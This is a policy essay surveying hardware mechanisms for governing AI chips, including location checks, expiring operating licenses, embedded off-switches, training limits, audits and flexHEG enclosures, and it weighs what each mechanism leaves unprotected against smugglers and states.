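Smugglers can easily hide a chip's presence in China from a landmark server by blocking the server's messages. The chip can run or train a model without answering them. The usual sign of diversion would therefore be a chip that stops answering or never checks in.

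Chips can go silent for innocent reasons, such as faults. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so a few silent chips would be little cause for suspicion. If several hundred went silent in the same week, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

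Officials' options after locating a chip depend on whom they find. Avellar explains that US law applies to foreign resellers and that the government can fine them without another country's help. Criminal cases against people abroad, however, may need extradition. A shell company may have closed by the time inspectors arrive, but officials can still block its known partners from buying more chips, and the evidence may help prosecutors find the people behind it.

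CSET, whose report Feldgoise co-wrote, also expects the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It describes the system's price as "feasible but non-trivial". It favors ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention and that limit its net value.

All of these benefits come from detecting a loss and penalizing someone for it. The lock on a nuclear weapon gives its owner time to notice a theft, find the weapon and retake it. Location checks can help the owner of a stolen chip notice the theft and find the chip sooner, but without a lock the new holder can use it immediately, and American agents can't retake it from a data center in China.

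The smuggler in the CNAS case who shipped 2,400 AI chips from Malaysia to China shows what the delay could be worth. Suppose each chip were as fast as an H100 and a location check revealed the loss on the first day. In the next 90 days the chips could still perform up to

2,400 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

about a fifth of the 10²⁶ that once triggered the American reporting rule for large training runs. Knowing where they were would not reduce that number.

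The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that location data could be used to find missing chips, but that locking or slowing them remotely would need further mechanisms. Foster now wants to add such a mechanism and plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

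## Can a stolen chip be made to stop working?

Representative Foster's planned bill would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and since 2024 researchers have been designing chips that could enforce such a rule. Each chip would need an operating license, a small signed file that permits a limited amount of work, and would stop or slow down when the license ran out. To keep using a stolen chip, thieves would have to renew the license or defeat the lock.

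An operating license is separate from the export license that a seller may need from the government. The chip itself reads it.

### What the chip checks

O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into licenses, a meter that measures how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that limits the chip once the allowance is used up. The licenses depend on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The issuer signs licenses with the private key, which it keeps secret. The chip stores the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. A thief who reads the public key out of a chip therefore can't sign a license, whereas someone who extracted the code from an early permissive action link could unlock it.

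The signature stops a thief from forging a license, but he might also try to reuse a genuine one. If each license names one chip, he can't use it to unlock others. If it also has a serial number, he can't load it into the same chip twice, as long as the chip keeps a secure record of the last number it accepted.

The meter could count multiplications, data sent to memory, electricity or time. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, a chip would use that up in about a week.

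### The first designs

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the scheme under the name "offline licensing". The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can obtain the license elsewhere and bring it to the chip on a drive. According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's scheme would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its license expired. At that level, the 2,400 chips smuggled from Malaysia would have the combined performance of 24 licensed chips.

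A smaller cut in performance would leave a smuggler with much more computing power. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 running language-model workloads and restricted parts of its memory system. Leaving an eighth of a resource available cut performance by up to 80%. With an 80% cut, 2,400 chips would still do the work of 480. Ma and Forzani are mainly concerned with a misbehaving AI model, which people might want to slow down while they investigate. They assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which a thief would try to do.

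RAND cited Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra features on Intel's processors, as a commercial precedent. It shows that a manufacturer can run a licensing system, but not that the system would withstand physical tampering, since few of Intel's customers would take a processor apart to avoid the fee.

CNAS published its own proposal the same month, calling for a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its operating license were up to date. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep using their chips.

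CNAS proposed introducing the system in stages. A firmware update would come first, then hardware that shows permanent signs of tampering, and finally hardware that resists tampering. Hardware that only shows tampering would deter a company that inspectors can visit and that fears getting caught, but it would do little about chips in a Chinese data center that no American inspector can enter.

Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, worked out the firmware stage in April 2024. In his design, the chip looks for an unused license in its permanent memory whenever it starts up or runs out of allowance. It checks the license, records the serial number, and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance. The chip then counts down the allowance as it works and halts at zero.

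He estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. More than two years later, Nvidia is making some foreign cloud companies install software that checks where their chips are but does not disable them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company will also send inspectors.

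The firmware design has a hardware limit. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 50 fuses would allow one license every 36 days over a five-year life. An owner who finds a flaw in any firmware version can also keep using that version indefinitely by never installing the next.

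### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the lock into the chip's own circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of separate "security blocks", and each block would control a small operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block gets its permission in six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls is off.
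2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to whoever issues licenses.
4. The issuer signs each nonce with the private key and sends back the results as licenses.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the license matches its own nonce.
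6. If both checks succeed, the block adds to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the operation stops.

The nonce serves the same purpose as the serial number in the firmware design. Each license is valid for only one nonce from one block. Petrie puts the chance of a nonce matching an earlier license at around 1 in 10²⁵, so old licenses are useless and the block doesn't need a permanent record of them. The block also holds no secret key that a thief could extract.

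The blocks would take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. For 10,000 blocks the share is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Petrie reports no working chip or simulation of the design. He bases his size estimates on published designs for the individual components, and he argues that the design is secure by reasoning about what an attacker would have to do.

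### Getting around the blocks

Nuclear weapon designers found that a lock buried inside a weapon only slowed an intruder, and then built weapons that disabled themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the flexHEG enclosure, sets the same standard for chips: even highly sophisticated tampering must not bypass the check without leaving the device "permanently inoperable".

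Petrie's blocks rely on their position to meet this standard. The lock's transistors would sit directly beside those of the operation it controls, so a slip while disabling the lock could ruin the operation's transistors. An attacker might use a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits, but the most common kind is too coarse for the features of the latest chips. The attacker would also have to repeat the work thousands of times on every chip.

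Suppose each attempt on a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and a failure ruins the chip. The chance of getting through all 10,000 blocks is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. He writes "every single" block in one place and a majority in another. If half were enough, the chance would rise to about 1 in 150, and someone with 2,400 chips could expect to unlock about 16.

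The multiplication also assumes that attempts are independent, but an intelligent adversary would look for one flaw that opens every block. This could be a mistake in the block's design or a weakness in the signature method. An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to check the physical layout.

His main remedy for shared flaws is to put several kinds of block in each chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid license must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake the next license. If the block allows one guess per second, that takes about a year. The designers of permissive action links similarly limited wrong tries, but a block that only slows guessing will eventually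 accept a fake license.

An expired license leaves the chip intact, unlike a bypass attempt. A new license makes the chip work again, so an owner who loses access by mistake only has to wait for one. But a thief can store the chip until someone finds a way to unlock it.

Petrie aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so he can tolerate a few being unlocked. He designed the blocks mainly to withstand a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats withstanding a government as a more ambitious test. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, doesn't think any such mechanism is safe enough to justify selling restricted chips to China or Russia. He would use one in countries where smuggling is a risk but the buyer is not an adversary. A company there could import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without an export license, or 1,700 if the chips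 had approved security features.

### Licenses and kill commands

A kill command is a message that tells a chip to shut down. The chip keeps working unless the message arrives, and nobody can reliably send it to a chip in an unknown place if the thief has shielded the chip and kept it off the internet. Engineers say that such a system fails open. Petrie chose an expiring license instead because it fails closed, meaning that a chip that loses contact eventually stops working.

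| Event | Kill command | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|
| A thief disconnects the chip | It keeps working | It stops when its allowance runs out |
| A lawful user loses the connection | The chip keeps working | The chip stops unless a license arrives another way |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can shut down connected chips | The thief can license any chip that accepts the key |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can shut down a chip | Every chip eventually stops for good |

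NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". It also rejects the comparison with smartphones' "find my phone" and "remote wipe" features, because those are optional and controlled by the phone's owner. Licenses have a single point of failure too, the signing key. But an attacker who stole the key to a kill command could stop every connected chip at once. To stop licensed chips, the attacker would have to interrupt license renewals, and lawful users would have until their licenses expired to get renewals working again. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each license, which leaves the question of who those parties should be.

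Unlike Foster's planned bill, the Chip Security Act doesn't require a lock of either kind. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the language it cites only bars reading the act as requiring them, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one.

### How long a license should last

Suppose licenses last 30 days and thieves take 1,000 chips at random points in that period. Some chips have a day left and others 29, so the average is 15:

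1,000 × 30 ÷ 2 = 15,000 chip-days

At the speed of an H100, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the old American reporting rule. A shorter license reduces the loss but makes lawful users depend more on renewal. The table's last column gives the share of lawful chips that would stop working during a three-day outage of the licensing service, assuming that owners renew only at the last moment and that renewal dates are evenly spread.

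| License period | Work left in 1,000 stolen chips | Renewals per chip per year | Lawful chips stopped by a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 chip-days | 365 | All |
| 7 days | 3,500 chip-days | 52 | 43% |
| 30 days | 15,000 chip-days | 12 | 10% |
| 90 days | 45,000 chip-days | 4 | 3% |

Owners could protect themselves by renewing early, but a thief would then be able to use the remaining days. If owners topped up their allowance to 30 days whenever it fell to 15, the average stolen chip would have 22.5 days left, and 1,000 stolen chips would provide 22,500 chip-days of use.

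With Petrie's security blocks, an ordinary theft would yield far less than the table suggests, because the allowance returns to zero when thieves unplug the server. The table's figures matter more if someone seizes a whole data center with the power on. But any power cut also resets the allowance for lawful owners, who then need new licenses even if the old ones had weeks left. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

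Petrie's firmware design also discards the current allowance when the power goes off, but unused licenses survive in the chip's memory. An owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue new ones.

Expiry alone does little about a smuggler who bought the chips lawfully. He can keep applying for licenses from Malaysia and forward the files to China, and the issuer will keep approving them until someone discovers the deception. The loss is then

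number of chips × (days until discovery + half the license period)

If 2,400 chips are stolen, the theft is discovered after 60 days, and each license lasts 30 days, the thief gets 180,000 chip-days of use. Shortening the license to one day would reduce that by only about 35,000 chip-days. Discovering the theft sooner would reduce it much more.

A location check could reveal that a chip has been moved. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody can verify its location. If the issuer required a successful check at every renewal, a chip in China would fail the first check after it was moved. The average loss would fall to 15 days per chip, or 36,000 chip-days for the whole shipment. The smuggler could still block the landmark servers' messages, but the chips would then stop working.

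### How far off such chips are

On Ansari's scale, off-switches and remote disablement are both technically plausible but lack working prototypes. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to be deployed. If companies began now, the new chips would come into wide use between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

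Petrie acknowledges several obstacles to his design. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and a defect in them could stop lawful work. Outsiders would need to examine the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys before they could trust the result. The nonces are a particular problem for secure data centers, because each request sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the building, and a guard would find it hard to tell this from encrypted secrets.

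The blocks can't be added to chips already in use, so thieves could concentrate on older models. This matters less the faster total computing power grows. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubling every 10 months. If that continued for four years, the total would grow about 28-fold, and the chips in use at the start would supply less than 4% of it.

### Weights and licensed work

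As in the stolen-server example, a lock on the chips doesn't protect unencrypted weights on the drives. If the weights are encrypted and the chips decrypt them at start-up, chips that stop completely can't run the model, but chips slowed under RAND's scheme might still load it and answer questions at a hundredth of the normal speed.

A license also doesn't limit what a lawful user does with the chip, because the meter counts clock cycles whether the work is permitted or forbidden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes measuring the allowance in arithmetic operations, so that anyone planning a very large training run would have to request more. The issuer could then ask what the work was for, but would need another way to check the answer. Petrie suggests that future licenses might permit only particular models or approved workloads, but he leaves that for later work.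 It would require a chip that can distinguish one kind of computation from another.

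## Can a chip refuse an unauthorized training run?

An expiring license can stop a thief, but not a lawful owner who plans a forbidden training run. Such a run is also hard to recognize from a single chip, because developers divide large runs among many thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that each chip in isolation may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To refuse the run, a chip would need trustworthy information about what the other chips are doing.

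### A month on 100,000 chips

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the old US reporting threshold, makes a convenient test case. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is more realistic. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

| Chips | Length of the run | Operations per chip |
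|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10²² |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10²¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 10²⁰ |

The larger the cluster, the less work each chip has to do. This is a problem for any per-chip allowance, such as the one Petrie's off-switches would enforce. To block the run on a million chips, regulators would have to limit each chip to less than three days of work, which would also stop nearly all lawful uses.

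An allowance caps the total work an owner's chips can do. A company with 5,000 chips, each licensed for a year, has about 1.8 million chip-days, which is too few for the run, but mainly because the company has so few chips. A company with 100,000 chips could complete the run on any allowance large enough to let it serve customers for a month.

### What a meter can count

A meter could count arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, which would measure training more directly. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. According to Ansari, reusing these counters would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

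Ansari doubts that Petrie's thousands of security blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, have room for defenses against attackers who study the chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. The flexHEG design would put one meter in a hardened enclosure, which is easier to protect but fails completely if someone gets inside. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and the enclosure for treaties.

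Even perfect meter readings would not show what the chips were used for. After 29 days, meters on 100,000 chips would show a total of 10²⁶ operations whether the owner had trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered customers' questions. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, when the whole data center is working on one model. The developer could also present successive stages of one run as unrelated projects, or split the run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² each.

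### Keeping clusters small

RAND's "fixed set" proposal would limit which chips can work together, so nobody would have to interpret what the chips are doing. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod, and each chip could exchange data at high speed only with others in its pod. Ansari mentions a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, an idea that came from a US Commerce Department request for comment. By comparison, links between H100s in the same server can carry 900 gigabytes per second.

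Small pods are attractive because they could still serve customers freely. Even a model with 400 billion weights fits on one eight-chip server. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years if confined to a pod of 1,000 chips.

O'Gara and colleagues note that chips in large clusters fail regularly, which makes a pod with fixed membership awkward to maintain. They describe an alternative, the adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with and connects to no more than a permitted number. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved project, but so could anyone able to forge the regulator's instructions. With either the fixed pod or the adjustable cap, a few compromised chips could also bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, whereas an attacker has to defeat a license on every chip.

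Training methods that need little communication are a more serious threat. In ordinary training, chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, often several times a minute. Suppose two pods each train a copy of the 400-billion-weight model and share their adjustments at one byte per weight. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending 400 gigabytes takes nearly seven minutes, which is far too long for ordinary training. But INTELLECT-1, a model trained by a low-communication method, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, so a seven-minute transfer would be tolerable. The limit would be much weaker if it allowed 1 gigabyte per second for each chip rather than for the whole pod, because the chips in a 1,000-chip pod could together send the 400 gigabytes in less than a second.

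In April 2026 Ansari reported that startups had used decentralized training methods to train models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but that it was unclear how well these methods would keep up with the largest runs. He found no published analysis of how slow the links between chips would have to be to prevent those runs without hindering legitimate scientific computing. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licenses or location checks, which work the same way however the chips are connected.

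### Checking the records

Inspectors could instead ask a developer to account for what its chips have done. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this, building on earlier work on proving how a model was trained. Combining the descriptions by Ansari and by Petrie and Aarne, the procedure is roughly this:

1. At intervals, firmware on each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
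2. The developer keeps the full snapshots of the weights, along with the code and training data.
3. Inspectors choose a sample of chips, and the developer produces snapshots that match their fingerprints.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that each snapshot really leads to the next.

The size of a forbidden run helps the inspectors. Suppose a company owns 500,000 chips and secretly used 100,000 of them for the run. If inspectors pick 20 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is

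1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

The developer would then have to invent an innocent training history that matched the fingerprints. Repeating parts of the training makes that difficult, but nobody has proved it impossible. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says such replays take little compute but give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a claim without revealing the data behind it, would give stronger assurance, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient at this scale. Because developers would be reluctant to show inspectors their models, Shavit suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster where the checks could run.

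Petrie and Aarne suggest combining audits with licenses. Records can't make a chip refuse work, but a regulator could withhold the next license from a company that fails an audit. Licenses and audits would both have to be short, because 100,000 chips could finish the whole 10²⁶ run within one 30-day license. With weekly licenses, a regulator could stop the run about a quarter of the way through if inspectors could complete an audit within the week.

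### Telling training from inference

Recognizing training while it is happening would be faster. During inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then adjusts the weights. These extra stages change how the chip uses power and memory.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could detect training on nine models of Nvidia chip without access to the AI model or its data. The software read nine built-in measurements once a second, including temperature and power use, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

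They then disguised the training in 20 different ways. The software detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest test, in which the evader knew how the software worked and used a disguise that was new to the software. All these figures assume that the measurements are genuine. An owner who controls the machine could report false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need tamper-resistant counters and signed reports.

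A probe that belongs to the inspector avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. They detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth, or at least 98% with an additional rule. The owner can't forge the probe's readings, but someone has to install it and probably guard it. The results may also differ on other chips.

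These experiments fill a gap in Ansari's April survey, which noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise.

A false alarm does more harm when it shuts down a chip than when it alerts an inspector, who can check it before acting. Rahman and Tajdari's software misclassified about 3% of the 30-second samples of other work as training. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips serving customers would shut down about 3,000 of them in the first 30 seconds, although the errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work. A regulator could require more certainty before a shutdown, but the software would then miss more real training. The software also can't tell whether training is permitted. A small, lawful fine-tuning job may look much like one chip's share of an enormous run.

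### A processor that follows the data

FlexHEG is a proposed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", which is meant to provide the missing information about other chips. The *flex HEGs memo* also required that regulators be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware, so the guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs.

Petrie and Aarne would connect it to an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. They think the most promising place for the interlock is the network card, which other companies could replace without redesigning the chip. The interlock would encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips could read it. They roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic over an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's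 own.

The guarantee processors could then keep a running count of the operations behind a model:

1. Each AI chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor gives it a new session number and a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds to the count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of counts for itself and every chip whose work it has used.
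4. The receiving processor merges that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

The list has a separate entry for each chip, which prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the answer back. If each message carried only a total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

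Servers that answer customers' questions rarely need to exchange results with one another, so their totals stay small. In a training run, all the chips exchange results, so each list soon approaches the total for the whole run. When the total reached 10²⁶, the guarantee processors could refuse the run by halting the chips, whatever the owner said about the work.

The owner might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to approve large amounts of outside data, or the guarantee processor to hold the data back for a time. With a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages of 10²⁶ would take at least 27 months of waiting between the ten stages. (They count ten delays and get 30 months.)

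An owner might also run several clusters in parallel and pass data between them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds' delay could slow this down. That seems optimistic if clusters synchronize as rarely as INTELLECT-1's did, because a five-second delay every 38 minutes would slow training by only 0.2%. The main constraint would then have to be the limit on unexplained data.

More complicated rules would require a fuller record of what the chips did. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation and that guarantee processors recompute a random portion to check the declarations. A guarantee processor about 1/192 as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell chip could check the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units. At 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second, so the guarantee processors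 would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

These controls depend on the enclosure around the chip. One design wraps the hardware in a fine conductive mesh. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the enclosure could then destroy the chip with a surge of stored electricity. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200, which is difficult for a sealed box. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although they can't estimate the cost per device.

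### When training is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from inference. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take most of the computing and can run on different chips from those that adjust the weights.

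Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 80,000 producing attempts and 20,000 adjusting the weights. A perfect classifier would correctly label 80% of the chips as running inference and 20% as training, even though all of them were being used to train one model. The dishonest developer in Petrie and Aarne's example claimed exactly that split. The published tests don't show how well classifiers handle this case. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp include reinforcement learning in the training runs they describe.

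Cluster limits have a similar weakness. The attempts are usually text, which passes easily over a slow link, although updated weights occasionally have to travel back. Chips designed to be inefficient at training wouldn't help much either, since they could still produce the attempts.

The flexHEG count handles this better because it follows data without classifying the work. When a chip sends an attempt to the chips that train on it, the count goes with it. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible exception for work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing out a chain of reasoning. The effect of this exception may be small, because the chip's count keeps running and the count sent with its next result would include the earlier failures.

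But the same method could count too much. If a developer trains a model on its customers' conversations, the operations that produced those conversations would also count toward the limit, and a few months of ordinary service might use up the whole training allowance. Engineers can't settle whether those operations should count, because that depends on what the rule is supposed to prevent.

A limit on training also doesn't cover methods that improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Ansari found almost no work on how hardware could govern inference.

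### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a new method cut the requirement tenfold, a run that now takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take the same time on 10,000. Building on an existing model can take even less compute. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,000 chips 29 days.

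Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. With flexHEG they could do this through an update, and they could refuse to renew the license of any chip that hadn't installed it. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could keep using the old limit for that long. Regulators couldn't lower the limit on a pod that the manufacturer had permanently fixed at 1,000 chips. A lower limit would also affect more universities and ordinary companies.

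It would also require regulators to find smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before controlling known ones does. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At today's efficiency, a hidden data center of that size would need 290 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. If efficiency improved tenfold, it could train an equally capable model in a month.

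The rules built into new chips would not apply to older ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect governments to keep a register of AI chips without the enclosure. They accept that malicious groups could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could govern the most powerful models. This is plausible only while the most dangerous models also need the most chips.

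### How ready the mechanisms are

Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy, these bear most directly on training:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Central to a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Yes |
| Telling training from other work | Deployable with a cooperative owner; near-term against disguise | No |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Yes |
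| Checking training records | Needs research and development | Yes |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | Yes |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development | Yes |
| Cluster limits | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative on the chip | No |

His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception. In Koopmanschap and Barten's review of eight proposed international agreements, seven included on-site inspectors and four included kill switches. The mismatch is less of a problem for domestic regulation, which can rely on cloud companies' records, identity checks and power to close accounts.

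The ratings reflect one author's reading of published work, and classified projects may be further along. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reached similar conclusions, giving its lowest rating to monitoring through chip hardware and its highest to controls at the data center level. This only partly confirms Ansari's ratings, because he drew on that paper for some of them.

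Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies are building this decade. They mention an existing prototype that measures power use, a small part of the design. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the full architecture or tested it against physical attacks. The think tank IFP has proposed a three-year program, at roughly $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry could develop further. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate is that adding the hardware to new AI chips and waiting for them to displace older ones could take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

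A delay could matter because governments can impose such designs most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

Ansari doesn't think governance hardware has to be tamper-proof. A company trying to avoid a rule will mostly attack software, and chips like the H100 already have some defenses against that. A well-funded criminal group might study a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. A state with a specialized laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. He worries more about a state adding a hidden weakness during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then have it.

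He therefore proposes making evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and ensuring that tampering by a state leaves evidence. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

This standard suits training limits better than secrecy. A single break-in can leak a model's weights permanently, even if it leaves evidence. Aarne and Petrie point out that evading rules on AI development would require compromising a large number of chips. If a company tampered with 10,000 chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, the run would still take 290 days, giving inspectors months to find a broken seal. Cluster limits lose most of this advantage if a few altered chips can connect thousands of unaltered ones.

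Tamper evidence is also weak against a government that no longer cares about getting caught. Petrie and Aarne say it is enough for verifying past work, but a binding promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting power to the whole data center as a simpler last resort. That works only if the inspectors, or someone willing to act for them, can reach the switch. If a government expelled the inspectors and bypassed the controls on 100,000 chips, it could finish the run in about a month.

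## What does each mechanism leave unprotected?

A training limit that could stop a run on 100,000 chips would not stop thieves from using a single server. Published proposals seldom describe such gaps. A table in CNAS's working paper on the chip supply chain matches location verification, cluster limits and offline licensing with the policy goals each might serve, but it doesn't list what each would fail to stop. The stolen server with eight AI chips is a convenient example for identifying what each mechanism leaves unprotected.

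### The stolen server again

The table assumes that each mechanism works perfectly and is the server's only protection, and that the thieves have no valid license. With confidential computing, the drives hold encrypted weights, but in the other columns anyone with the drives can read the weights.

The last two rows cover cases beyond the server. In one, the thieves copy the weights to chips that need no license, such as older chips. In the other, the chips' lawful owner starts a prohibited training run without stealing anything.

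| Can the holder do this? | Confidential computing | Location verification | Operating license | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights on the stolen server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the model on it | Depends on the key server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train another model on it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, below the limit |
| Use its chips at all | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run copied weights on unlicensed chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
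| Break a training rule as lawful owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Location verification has a "yes" in every row, although it is the most prominent mechanism in American legislation. It may give police a lead after a theft, but it does not constrain a lawful owner, whose chips are where they should be.

An operating license stops every use of the stolen chips, but the thieves can still copy the weights and run the model on chips that don't require a license. Only confidential computing prevents them from copying usable weights, but they can still run the model on the stolen server if the key server accepts any genuine chip.

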